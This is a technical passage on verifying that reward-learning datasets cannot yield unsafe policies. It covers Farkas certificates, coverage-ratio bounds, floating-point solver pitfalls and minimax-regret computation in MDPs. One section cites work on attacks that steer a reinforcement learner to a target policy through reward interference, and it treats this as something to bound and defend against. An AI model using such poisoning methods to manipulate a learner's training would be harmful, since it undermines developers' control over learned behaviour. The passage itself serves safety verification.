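A missing label is not always harmful. Suppose the second action has no labels and the weights are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The learner may overrate the second action by any amount, but this leads to a regret of only 0.2. That is below the limit of 0.5, so the threshold is still 0.1, the error from overrating the third action.

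Missing labels on a good action can do as much harm as missing labels on a bad one. If a has no weight in the two-state problem, its learned reward can drop to 0 without adding to the error. All four actions then have a learned reward of 0, so every policy is optimal under the learned reward and the threshold is 0.

Bounds on the learned reward help if they mean that several rewards must be inflated at once to make an unsafe policy optimal. Suppose that b has no labels and the weights for a, b, c and d are 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Without bounds, the threshold is 0, because overrating b is enough and b has weight 0. If the learner cannot output a reward above 1, c or d must also rise to 1, so the threshold is 0.1. With the original weights, the same cap raises the threshold from 0.15 to 0.2. In the three-action problem, a cap of 1 does not change the threshold, because the third action's reward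 only has to reach 1.

If each label has its own tolerance instead of an error budget, the weights don't matter. Every reward in the two-state problem can then be off by up to t in either direction. Once t reaches 0.5, a can fall to 0.5 and b and d can rise to 0.5, so a bad policy can be optimal. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that their condition reproduces an earlier result of this type, in which an attack on a finite MDP succeeds only if the allowed change per reward exceeds a critical value.

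### The number of policies

The analyst has to solve one linear program for each unsafe policy, and the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Ten states and two actions give 1,024 policies, which would take about one second on a computer that solves a thousand programs a second. Twenty states and four actions give about 1.1 trillion, which would take the same computer about 35 years.

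One linear program cannot cover the whole list, because the rewards that make at least one unsafe policy optimal need not form a convex set. In the three-action problem with a regret limit of 0.2, the second and third actions are both unsafe. The learned reward (1, 1, 0) makes the second action optimal, and (1, 0, 1) makes the third optimal, but their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), makes only the first optimal. If two rewards satisfy a system of linear inequalities, their average does too, so no such system can describe exactly this set of rewards.

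Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues face the same obstacle. They use one convex program to test whether an attacker can steer a learner to a target policy with an amount of interference that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. Several targets can share a program if they visit the same states. They conclude that policies with different occupancy measures have to be listed and a program solved for each.

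The analyst can avoid solving some of the programs. Policies that differ only in states they never visit can share one. The lower bound from coverage also rules out many candidates if the analyst starts with the policies that have the smallest bounds. In the two-state problem, solving the program for (b,d) first gives 0.15. The bound for (b,c) is 0.2, so that policy cannot lower the safety threshold and the analyst can skip its program. But the analyst still has to go through the whole list of policies to compute the bounds.

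Showing that data are unsafe takes less work than showing that they are safe. One policy with a threshold at or below the budget is enough, so trying a few likely policies may quickly succeed, and the witness is easy to check. If this search finds nothing, an untested policy may still have a lower threshold. To avoid listing every policy, Regan and Boutilier let a mixed-integer program choose the policy and the reward together when they compute a policy's largest regret, although this still takes a lot of computation in large problems. Choosing rewards that keep a learner away from bad policies is also hard. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) proves that finding even an approximately optimal change of this kind is NP-hard.

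## Proving that no unsafe reward exists, and checking the proof

A witness proves that data are unsafe, and anyone can check it with arithmetic. A solver's report that no witness exists is weaker evidence on its own, because solvers make rounding errors. But whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by some non-negative number and add the results to get a false statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The list of these multipliers is the infeasibility certificate.

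### Farkas' lemma

The theorem behind certificates is Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. Let Ax ≤ b be a system of linear inequalities, where x holds the unknowns and each row of A, with its entry in b, is one inequality. Exactly one of these two systems has a solution:

```
(1)   A x ≤ b
(2)   y ≥ 0,   yᵀA = 0,   yᵀb < 0
```

The vector y contains the multipliers. The second system requires them to cancel every unknown on the left and leave a negative number on the right. The two systems can't both have solutions, because that would imply 0 = yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb < 0.

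We can show that one of the two systems must have a solution by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Each inequality containing an unknown gives a lower or upper limit on it. A suitable value exists exactly when every lower limit is at most every upper limit, and each of these conditions is a sum of positive multiples of two inequalities. In the three-action problem, V must be at least 1 + z₁ and 0.8 + z₂ and must equal z₃, so eliminating V leaves z₃ ≥ 1 + z₁ and z₃ ≥ 0.8 + z₂. After we eliminate all the unknowns, only inequalities between numbers remain, each a non-negative combination of the original inequalities. If they are all true, we can work backwards and choose a value for each unknown, which solves the first system. If one is false, the multipliers that produced it solve the second.

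Elimination only adds, multiplies and divides. So if all the entries of A and b are fractions, there is a solution or a certificate made of fractions, which can be checked exactly. In *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024) used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove several versions of the lemma for any linearly ordered field, including the fractions.

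For each unsafe policy there are two linear systems, and by the lemma exactly one of them has a solution. In the first system the unknowns are the learned reward, its errors and the values V, and a solution is called a witness. The unknowns in the second system are multipliers, and a solution is called a certificate. The data are therefore safe when no unsafe policy has a witness, or equivalently when every unsafe policy has a certificate.

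### Certificates for the two examples

In the three-action problem, the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, the data weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the third action is unsafe. For the third action to be optimal, it must beat or equal the first under the learned reward, so z₃ − z₁ ≥ 1. Multiply this by 0.1:

```
0.1 ≤ 0.1 z₃ − 0.1 z₁ ≤ 0.1 e₃ + 0.1 e₁ ≤ 0.5 e₁ + 0.4 e₂ + 0.1 e₃ ≤ ε
```

If the budget ε is below 0.1, this is a contradiction, so the data are safe. The factor cannot be larger than 0.1, because the coefficient of e₃ would then exceed the third action's data weight.

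Written out in full, the certificate has a multiplier for every line of the unsafe system:

| Line | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| V − z₁ ≥ 1 | 0.1 |
| V − z₂ ≥ 0.8 | 0 |
| z₃ − V = 0 | 0.1 |
| e₁ + z₁ ≥ 0 | 0.3 |
| e₁ − z₁ ≥ 0 | 0.2 |
| e₂ + z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.2 |
| e₂ − z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.2 |
| e₃ + z₃ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| e₃ − z₃ ≥ 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 e₁ − 0.4 e₂ − 0.1 e₃ ≥ −ε | 1 |

All the unknowns cancel, and what remains is 0 ≥ 0.1 − ε. With a budget of 0.09 this reads 0 ≥ 0.01. (An equation can have a multiplier of either sign, since it counts as two opposite inequalities.)

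The two-state problem has two unsafe policies, so it needs two certificates. The policy (b,c) moves to state 1 and stays there. If it is optimal, its learned return is at least that of always taking a:

```
R̂(b) + R̂(c) ≥ 2 R̂(a)        so    z(b) + z(c) − 2 z(a) ≥ 2
```

Multiplying by 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, none larger in size than the data weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The left side is then at most ε, and the right side is 0.2.

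The policy (b,d) goes back and forth. One round trip earns R̂(b) + 0.5 R̂(d), and taking a twice earns 1.5 R̂(a). Both end in state 0, so if (b,d) is optimal,

```
R̂(b) + 0.5 R̂(d) ≥ 1.5 R̂(a)   so    z(b) + 0.5 z(d) − 1.5 z(a) ≥ 1.5
```

Multiplying by 0.1 again gives ε ≥ 0.15. A budget below 0.15 contradicts both results.

The earlier argument about accurate labels with a tolerance of 0.3 is also a certificate. Adding R̂₃ ≤ 0.3, R̂₁ ≥ 0.7 and R̂₃ ≥ R̂₁, each with a multiplier of 1, gives the contradiction 0.3 ≥ 0.7.

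### The coverage-ratio bound

The examples all compare an unsafe policy with a better one. Let η be the occupancy measure of the unsafe policy π, and let ν be the occupancy measure of any other policy. If π is optimal under R̂, its learned return is at least that of ν. (A certificate proves this by using the numbers ν(s,a) as multipliers on the Bellman inequalities.) Hence

```
R̂·η ≥ R̂·ν
(R̂ − R)·(η − ν) ≥ R·(ν − η)
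```

In words, the perturbation must make up all the true return that π loses to ν. Now multiply the second line by the largest number κ for which κ|η(s,a) − ν(s,a)| ≤ D(s,a) for every state and action. The left side is then at most the weighted average error. This κ is one divided by the largest ratio of occupancy difference to data weight, so

```
threshold of π ≥ R·(ν − η) / (largest value of |η(s,a) − ν(s,a)| / D(s,a))
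```

When ν belongs to the truly best policy, the numerator is the unnormalised regret of π, and the formula is the easily computed lower bound used earlier to skip some linear programs. If a pair has no data and the two policies use it equally often, its ratio counts as zero. If one policy uses it more often than the other, the ratio is infinite and the bound is 0. The linear programs of Kim, Zhang and colleagues use a similar ratio as their variable, a competitor's occupancy divided by the expert's. Coverage bounds for language models also rely on such ratios.

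Comparing with a slightly worse policy can give a larger bound than comparing with the best one, if the data cover it better. Suppose that three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and data weights of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5. Comparing the third action with the first gives a bound of only 0.01, because the data barely cover the first action. Comparing it with the second, which is almost as good and much better covered, gives 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.441. A policy that takes the first action 2% of the time and the second 98% of the time has a true return of 0.902, and all three ratios are 2, so the bound rises to 0.451. This is the exact threshold, because the all-zero reward makes the third action optimal and has an error of 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.451.

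Splitting the comparison also helps when several actions are equally good. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, comparing the bad action with an equal mixture of the two good ones halves the largest ratio. This raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2, which is the exact threshold.

In general, the largest value of the bound over all ν equals the threshold. The V terms cancel only if the multipliers on the Bellman inequalities satisfy the flow equations up to scale, which makes them a multiple of some policy's occupancy measure. By Farkas' lemma, every budget below the threshold has multipliers that prove it safe. The analyst doesn't have to guess the comparison policy, because a solver that minimises the weighted error normally returns the multipliers along with the solution.

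### Covering every unsafe policy

A certificate for one policy excludes only that policy. A proof that the data are safe needs a certificate for each group of unsafe deterministic policies that share an occupancy measure, and a check that no such group is missing.

Each certificate is small. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that, for a system with d unknowns, some certificate has at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. With 32 states and 4 actions, this is at most 289. With only an error budget, it is enough to store the comparison policy, since the other multipliers follow from it. The difficulty is the number of policies. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (Ye, Amin and Özdağlar, 2026) studies the related question of whether given measurements determine the optimal decision for every cost vector in a set. It proves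 that deciding this is coNP-hard, even with no measurements. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, a "yes" to that question does not always have a short proof.

A cruder bound covers the whole list at once. Let M(s,a) be the largest discounted number of times that any policy can take action a in state s. Two occupancy measures can never differ by more than M(s,a) on that pair, so every policy with a normalised regret of at least L has

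```
threshold ≥ L × (best return − worst return) / (largest value of M(s,a) / D(s,a))
```

Finding every M(s,a) takes one linear program per pair, or 128 programs instead of billions of billions. In the three-action problem with L = 0.5, the crude bound is 0.05, half the exact threshold. In the two-state problem, every unsafe policy has a regret of 1, so the bound with L = 1 applies to all of them and gives the exact threshold of 0.15. When the crude bound exceeds the budget, the analyst doesn't need the list.

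### Which data distributions are safe

So far the data weights have been fixed. With a fixed regret limit and budget, the weights can become unknowns instead. Write λ for κν. The conditions for a certificate are then

```
λ(s,a) ≥ 0   and   κ ≥ 0
Σₐ λ(s′,a) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) λ(s,a) = κ μ(s′)      for every s′
|κ η(s,a) − λ(s,a)| ≤ D(s,a)                     for every s and a
R·λ − κ R·η > ε
```

These conditions are linear in λ, κ and D together, since η and R are fixed. A data distribution is safe if and only if the conditions have a solution for every unsafe policy. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the safe distributions form a convex set. If two labelling plans are each safe at a given budget, any mixture of them is also safe at that budget.

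For the three-action problem with a regret limit of 0.5, eliminating λ and κ leaves three inequalities:

```
D₃ > ε
0.2 D₁ + 0.8 D₃ > ε
D₁ + 0.8 D₂ > ε
```

Each inequality excludes one learned reward. The first excludes (1, 0.8, 1), the second excludes 0.8 for every action, and the third excludes 0 for every action. With a budget of 0.12, the original weights fail the first inequality. Weights of 0.05, 0.82 and 0.13 pass it but fail the second, because 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.114, which is below the budget. So labelling the bad action often enough to pass the first inequality doesn't guarantee safety if the good action has too few labels.

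### Solver errors in both directions

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. The default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ in the commercial solver Gurobi (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*) and 10⁻⁷ in the open-source solver HiGHS (*Feasibility and optimality*). Tolerances can make an impossible system look solvable. In an example from the manual of the modelling package JuMP (*Tolerances and numerical issues*), x must be at least 0 and also equal to −10⁻⁸, and HiGHS accepts x = 0 as a solution.

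In a safety test, this mistake makes safe data look unsafe. In the three-action problem, a budget of 0.0999999 is safe, but the reward (1, 0.8, 1) exceeds it by only 10⁻⁷, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may accept that reward as a witness. The mistake is more likely in large datasets with rare actions. If the third action has one label in a million, its threshold is one millionth, which is no larger than the tolerance. Multiplying the budget line by the number of labels, so that it contains counts instead of shares, largely removes this problem.

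Small violations can also add up. Another of JuMP's examples minimises one of 8,192 variables, and the correct answer is 0.848. With its default tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the solver SCS reported that it had solved the problem and returned a value of about 0.00003. No constraint was off by more than about 0.00005, but more than 8,000 variables that should have been at least zero were slightly negative. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ gave the right answer.

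The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a solver that wrongly reports "infeasible" would make unsafe data look safe. Gurobi demonstrates this kind of error by randomly changing the units of the variables in a standard test problem, which leaves the problem mathematically equivalent. With factors of up to 10³ or 10⁷, the solver still found the same optimal value, although it struggled at 10⁷. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded. In the tests in *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019), a floating-point solver wrongly declared one problem infeasible and three unbounded, and exact tests rejected all four claims.

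Rounding can also corrupt the list of unsafe policies before any linear program runs. Suppose the regret limit in the three-action problem is 0.2, which is exactly the second action's regret. Standard double-precision arithmetic computes that regret, 1 − 0.8, as 0.19999999999999996, so a program that compares this value with 0.2 leaves the second action off the list. It then reports a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.08 and wrongly certifies a budget of 0.09.

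### Strict inequalities and contradictory data

Strict comparisons, such as "the first action is better than the third", need Motzkin's transposition theorem, which extends Farkas' lemma to strict inequalities (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Motzkin transposition theorem*). A certificate may then end in 0 > 0, provided that at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier. For example, adding R̂₁ > R̂₃ and R̂₃ ≥ R̂₁ gives 0 > 0.

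Such a certificate is valid but fragile. A learned reward that puts the first action ahead by 10⁻¹² satisfies the strict comparison, but a training run may not distinguish the two actions. A floating-point solver can't reliably distinguish "greater" from "equal" either. *SWITSS* (2020), which describes a tool that computes Farkas certificates for MDPs, uses the same remedy as Buchheim and Duer and maximises the amount by which each strict inequality holds. The maximum shows how much room there is for error. If the maximum is tiny, it is better to write an explicit margin into the data system and justify it.

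A certificate can also be valid only because the data are inconsistent. For the cycle of three preferences with margins, setting the multiplier on each comparison to 1 gives a certificate for any policy being tested. The conditions that make the bad policy optimal all have a multiplier of zero, so the contradiction comes from the data alone. But non-zero multipliers on those conditions don't prove that the data are consistent, because a contradictory system has many certificates and a solver may return any of them.

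The reward stored from the earlier consistency check shows that the data are not contradictory. If a test finds certificates for all deterministic policies, including good ones, that is a quick sign that the data are contradictory, because every reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy.

### Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic

Gokavarapu's checker rejects a certificate if any multiplier is negative, if the combined coefficients are not exactly zero, or if the combined right-hand side is not negative. Similarly simple checks are enough for a research proof in graph theory, *The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true* (2026), which uses integer certificates to rule out solutions of linear systems. Checking them takes only addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

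The second step must be checked exactly. Suppose the multipliers leave a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ on V where it should be zero, and the combined inequality is 10⁻⁹ V ≤ −0.01. V = −10⁷ satisfies this inequality, so it is not a contradiction, but a checker that tolerates such small errors would still accept it as one. *SWITSS* offers such a tolerance because rounding can make genuine certificates fail an exact check, but a proof of safety should not rely on it.

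If every unknown has a lower and an upper limit, small leftovers can be harmless. For example, if V lies between −2 and 2, a leftover of 10⁻⁹ V is too small to make up for a contradiction of 0.01. Gurobi's *FarkasDual* gives multipliers that combine the system into one inequality that no point within the variables' limits can satisfy, and a companion value gives the smallest amount by which any such point violates it. The signs need care because Gurobi returns negative multipliers for "greater than or equal" inequalities.

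For an error budget, a simpler way to avoid leftovers is to round the comparison policy instead of the multipliers. We first read the comparison policy from the solver's output and round its action probabilities to simple fractions that add up to 1. We then solve the flow equations for ν and η in exact fractions and compute the coverage-ratio bound from them. The bound is valid for every comparison policy, so rounding can only make it slightly weaker. Any budget below the bound is safe for the policy under test.

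With other data constraints, one can use an exact solver. *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner, 2023) describes a method that does most of the solving in fast floating-point arithmetic, uses exact fractions to correct the errors, and raises the precision when this fails. If the floating-point step reports that a problem is infeasible, the method checks this by exactly solving a second problem, which always has a solution and whose best value shows whether the original problem has one.

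*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an optimisation package that can solve problems with fractional data exactly and write its derivation to a file, including the multipliers used to derive each inequality. Separate programs can check the file, and one of them has a formal proof of correctness. The file covers only the problem that remains after presolving, an initial simplification, so a full proof requires either checking that step too or turning presolving off.

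Exact arithmetic also requires exact inputs. A reward of 0.8 should be entered as 4/5, and transition probabilities must add up to exactly 1, so three equal probabilities should be entered as 1/3 rather than 0.333. The checker should itself build the inequalities from the MDP and the data. If it reads them from the solver's files, it may verify a correct proof about the wrong inequalities.

### Checking a witness

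The best way to check a witness is to solve the MDP again under the learned reward. The analyst first substitutes that reward into the data constraints, then computes the bad policy's regret under the true reward, and finally compares the policy's return under the learned reward with the highest return any policy achieves under it. Comparing returns is safer than comparing policies, because a planning program may output a different policy when several are equally good.

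The analyst can also do the last step exactly, by solving the linear equations for the policy's value in fractions and then checking with the Bellman inequalities that no policy earns more, as with the two-state witness.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses inequalities of this kind to check software that analyses MDPs. Such software can give wrong results because of programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, or mistakes in outside tools such as linear programming solvers. TheP​aper's checker has a computer-checked proof that it is correct, and it was used to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. The problems in the paper have no discount factor, so the Bellman equations can have spurious solutions, and some of the certificates need extra information to exclude them. With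 γ below 1, the equations have only one solution, so the inequalities alone are enough.

A witness may fail the exact check only because of rounding. The small increase that breaks ties in the bad policy's favour usually fixes this too, and the analyst can then check the new reward against the budget. If the new reward exceeds the budget and no exact certificate exists either, the budget is too close to the threshold for floating-point results to be reliable, and only an exact solution of the linear program can determine the answer.

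## Testing when the true reward is unknown, and what it costs to compute

The search for a witness requires the true reward R, which nobody knows outside simulations and benchmarks. People have at best a set of plausible true rewards, such as the confidence intervals from a batch of labels. Regret then depends on which member of the set is the true reward, which raises three questions: how much a given policy could lose, which policy has the smallest worst-case loss, and whether the data already determine the best policy.

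People rated the three actions with unknown rewards 50, 40 and 10 times. With 95% confidence, the first action's reward lies between 0.681 and 1, the second's between 0.455 and 0.945, and the third's between 0 and 0.589. These limits are linear inequalities, so the plausible rewards form a polytope, in this case a box. Regan and Boutilier allow any bounded polytope, so comparisons and demonstrations can narrow the set too. The polytope has to be bounded because doubling every reward doubles every regret, so with comparisons alone and no limit on the size of the rewards, the worst-case regret would be either zero or infinite.

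### How much a given policy could lose

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks a plausible reward and a rival policy, so that the rival wins by as much as possible. That margin is the policy's maximum regret. If η is the policy's occupancy measure and η′ the rival's,

```
maximum regret of η = largest value of R·η′ − R·η over all plausible R and all η′
```

For the three actions, the adversary's best choices are easy to find by hand:

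| Policy | Worst plausible reward | Rival | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0.681, 0.945, 0 | second | 0.264 |
| Always the second action | 1, 0.455, 0 | first | 0.545 |
| Always the third action | 1, 0.455, 0 | first | 1 |

The definition of safe data extends to the case where the true reward is unknown. If the learned reward also lies inside the intervals, a learner can end up with any policy that is optimal for some reward inside them, so the data are safe if every such policy has a maximum regret below the limit. In this example the third action is never optimal, so the largest maximum regret among these policies is the second action's 0.545. With only five labels on the third action, that action can be optimal, and the largest maximum regret rises to 1. Always taking the first action has a maximum regret of 0.264 in both cases, so a developer who has already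 trained a policy may be able to certify it even when the data are unsafe.

These figures are in units of reward. Normalised regret is awkward to use when the true reward is unknown, because it divides by the gap between the best and worst policies, which changes with the reward. If the true rewards are 0.681, 0.945 and 0.589, the first action loses 0.264 out of a range of only 0.356, a normalised regret of 0.74. Raw regret is easier to interpret when the ratings have a fixed scale, and Regan and Boutilier use it throughout.

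The calculation is easy when the list of plausible rewards is short. If ten experts each write down a reward function, the analyst solves ten MDPs and takes the largest regret. This is also the largest regret over all weighted averages of the ten rewards, because the best return is convex in the reward and the policy's own return is linear, which makes regret convex. But a polytope described by inequalities may have far too many corners to list. For example, bounding the reward of each of 128 state-action pairs by an interval gives a box with 2¹²⁸ corners.

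### The mixed-integer program

The adversary's problem multiplies two unknowns, the reward and the rival's occupancy measure, so it is not a linear program. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by describing the rival through its values V and through indicators I(s,a), which are 1 for the action the rival takes in each state and 0 for the others. In the notation used so far, the program is

```
maximise     μ·V − R·η
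subject to   V(s) ≤ R(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) + M(s,a) · (1 − I(s,a))    for every s and a
             Σₐ I(s,a) = 1, with every I(s,a) either 0 or 1                  for every s
             R satisfies the data inequalities
```

When I(s,a) is 1, the term with M disappears, and V(s) can be at most the value of that action. When I(s,a) is 0, the constant M(s,a) is large enough that the constraint has no effect. Regan and Boutilier keep M as small as they safely can by setting it to the best value obtainable with every reward at its highest, minus the value of the action with every reward at its lowest.

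A mixed-integer program has both continuous and whole-number unknowns. Solvers handle it by branching: they fix some indicators, bound what the rest could achieve, and discard branches that cannot beat the best solution so far. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are 128 indicators. A solver that runs out of time still has an upper bound on the maximum regret, and if that bound is below the limit, the policy is safe.

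To save time, Regan and Boutilier also let the indicators take fractional values, which turns the program into a linear one. The rival can then spread its choice over several actions and collect part of the M term on each, so V comes out too high. They therefore keep only the reward that the relaxed program selects, and solve the MDP for that reward. The resulting regret occurs under a plausible reward, so it is a lower bound on the maximum. If this bound is high, the policy is dangerous, but the method can't certify that a policy is safe.

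The three-action example shows how loose the lower bound can be. For the policy that always takes the first action, M is 0.319, 0.545 and 1, and the relaxed program reaches 0.319 instead of 0.264. One of its optimal solutions has rewards of 0.681, 0.68 and 0.589, with the rival split between the second and third actions. The first action is the best under those rewards, so the lower bound is 0. Regan and Boutilier discard the 0.319, but it is a valid upper bound. It would certify the policy for a limit of 0.35, though not for 0.3.

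Is there some cleverer method that is always fast? Almost certainly not, and a small construction shows why. Suppose a one-step decision starts in one of n states with equal probability, and state i offers two actions worth xᵢ and −xᵢ, with xᵢ somewhere between −1 and 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state earns 0 on average. The best policy earns the average of the absolute values |xᵢ|, so this is also the coin-tosser's regret. Now suppose the only other thing known about the rewards is one equation,

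```
a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = 0
```

where the aᵢ are given positive whole numbers. The maximum regret is 1 exactly when every xᵢ can be 1 or −1, that is, when the whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, a standard example of an NP-hard problem. No algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few researchers believe.

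### The policy with the smallest worst-case regret

If one policy's maximum regret is too high, another policy's may be lower. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. For the three actions it is 0.178, and the policy that achieves it takes the first action with probability 0.674 and the second with probability 0.326. The best deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 0.264. Randomising helps because no single reward is bad for both actions.

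An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over the possible rewards. It is faster to compute but can be too cautious. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.3 and another is worth between 0.2 and 1. Maximin picks the first, which could be worse than the second by as much as 0.7, even though the second could be worse than the first by at most 0.1.

For a short list of plausible rewards, the minimax policy takes one linear program once the best return for each reward has been computed. For a polytope, Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which builds up the list as it goes. A master program finds the policy with the smallest regret over the rewards found so far. The mixed-integer program then finds the worst plausible reward for that policy, and the new reward joins the list. For the three actions this takes three rounds:

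| Round | Policy from the master program | Regret over the list so far | True maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always the first action (an arbitrary start) | none yet | 0.264 |
| 2 | Always the second action | 0 | 0.545 |
| 3 | First with probability 0.674, second with 0.326 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

The master program considers only some of the rewards, so its value is at most the minimax regret, which in turn is at most the maximum regret of any policy. When the master program's value equals a policy's maximum regret, that policy is optimal. If the user stops earlier, the last column still gives a guarantee for the policy in that row, provided the mixed-integer program was solved exactly. With the relaxed program, the last column is only a lower bound on that policy's maximum regret, and the method may fail to converge, leaving only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

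When the reward is unknown, working backwards one step at a time, as most planning algorithms do, can overstate a policy's worst-case regret, because all the steps share the same reward. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that, for one fixed reward, a policy's regret is the expected sum of the shortfalls of its individual actions. But suppose a system chooses twice between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth w, where w is between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. A policy that takes the risky option first and the safe one second loses at most 0.5, which happens when w is 0 or 1. An adversary who could reset w at each step would choose 0 and then 1, making the loss appear to be 1. Regan and Boutilier reject the step-by-step method for this reason.

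In their experiments on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. Nearly all the computation time went to the mixed-integer program rather than the master program. Computation time grew faster than the number of states, and they concluded that the exact method is practical only for small MDPs. The relaxed version was much faster, and its minimax regret was wrong by well under 10% on average. In a resource-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions, each computation took less than 3 seconds. These are good results for finding a sensible policy, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a small error in any particular case.

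In *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard and gave algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a finite list of possible MDPs that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards, and they allow only deterministic policies. They show that finding the best policy is NP-hard. Their proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a list of MDPs for which some policy has zero regret exactly when the formula can be made true. This doesn't contradict the easy case above, in which only the rewards differ and the policy may randomise.

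Lutz and colleagues also consider the case where someone identifies the true MDP just before the system starts work, and the system can then choose from a few policies prepared in advance. Across their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the three-action example, two prepared policies eliminate regret because only the first and second actions can ever be best.

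### Policies that are optimal for some plausible reward

The adversary only needs to consider rival policies that are optimal for some plausible reward, because once the reward is chosen, the strongest rival is a policy that is optimal for it. These policies are called non-dominated. In the three-action problem, they are the first and second actions and their mixtures, and listing the two deterministic policies is enough. They are also the policies that a learner could end up with, so the same list works for the safety test for the data.

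Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, replaced the mixed-integer program with one small linear program for each non-dominated policy. This made constraint generation roughly ten times faster in tests with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states. They also tested Xu and Mannor's single linear program, which includes all the non-dominated policies at once. It took more than 100 seconds for MDPs with over 1,000 such policies.

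To find the list, the algorithm starts with one non-dominated policy. For each policy on the list, it considers taking a different action once in some state and then following the policy as before. A linear program searches for a plausible reward under which this change beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and adds the optimal policy. The list is complete when the linear program finds no such reward for any change to any policy on it. The basic version assumes that every state has a positive starting probability, because a change in a state where the system cannot start would have no effect.

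The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list. So if a class of MDPs has only polynomially many non-dominated policies, its minimax regret takes only polynomial time. The number of states turns out to matter much less than the number of unknowns in the reward. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, the average list grew from 3.5 policies with 4 states to 11.3 with 64 states. With 64 states and more attributes, the growth was much steeper:

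| Attributes that affect the reward | Average number of non-dominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) makes the search faster. The rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a polytope, and these polytopes tile the whole set of plausible rewards. The algorithm starts in one polytope, crosses each of its borders to find the neighbours, and continues until it has visited every polytope. Its running time grows linearly with the number of non-dominated policies, which it cannot reduce. In the paper's experiments, it was faster by orders of magnitude.

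Like the relaxed program, an incomplete list of policies gives the adversary fewer rivals to choose from, so the computed regret may be too low. With the list, though, the error can be bounded. If, for every plausible reward, the best policy on the list has a return within 0.02 of the best possible return, then adding 0.02 to the computed maximum regret gives a valid upper bound, which can certify a policy.

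*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, by Regan and Boutilier, describes an algorithm that tracks this largest shortfall. Within each tile, the shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks the corners and adds to the list the policy that is optimal at the worst one. In one set of tests, the shortfall fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. Regan and Boutilier prove that the maximum regret of the policy computed from the partial list exceeds the lowest achievable by at most twice the shortfall.

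### Whether the data already determine the best policy

Sometimes nobody needs to weigh up worst cases, because the data leave only one answer. Bennouna and colleagues ask when this is so for any linear program with an unknown cost vector. Each measurement gives the exact value of a weighted sum of the costs, and they call a dataset that always determines all the optimal decisions a sufficient decision dataset. Their setting translates directly to MDPs:

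| In the linear program | In an MDP |
|---|---|
| Cost vector | True reward with its sign reversed |
| Set of feasible decisions | Polytope of occupancy measures |
| One measurement | Exact reward of one state-action pair, or exact return of one run |
| Decisions that are optimal for some plausible cost | Non-dominated policies |

Their theorem applies when the plausible set is convex and open, meaning that it doesn't include its own boundary. In MDP terms, the data are sufficient if and only if

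```
every difference η − η′ between two non-dominated policies
is a weighted sum of the measured directions
```

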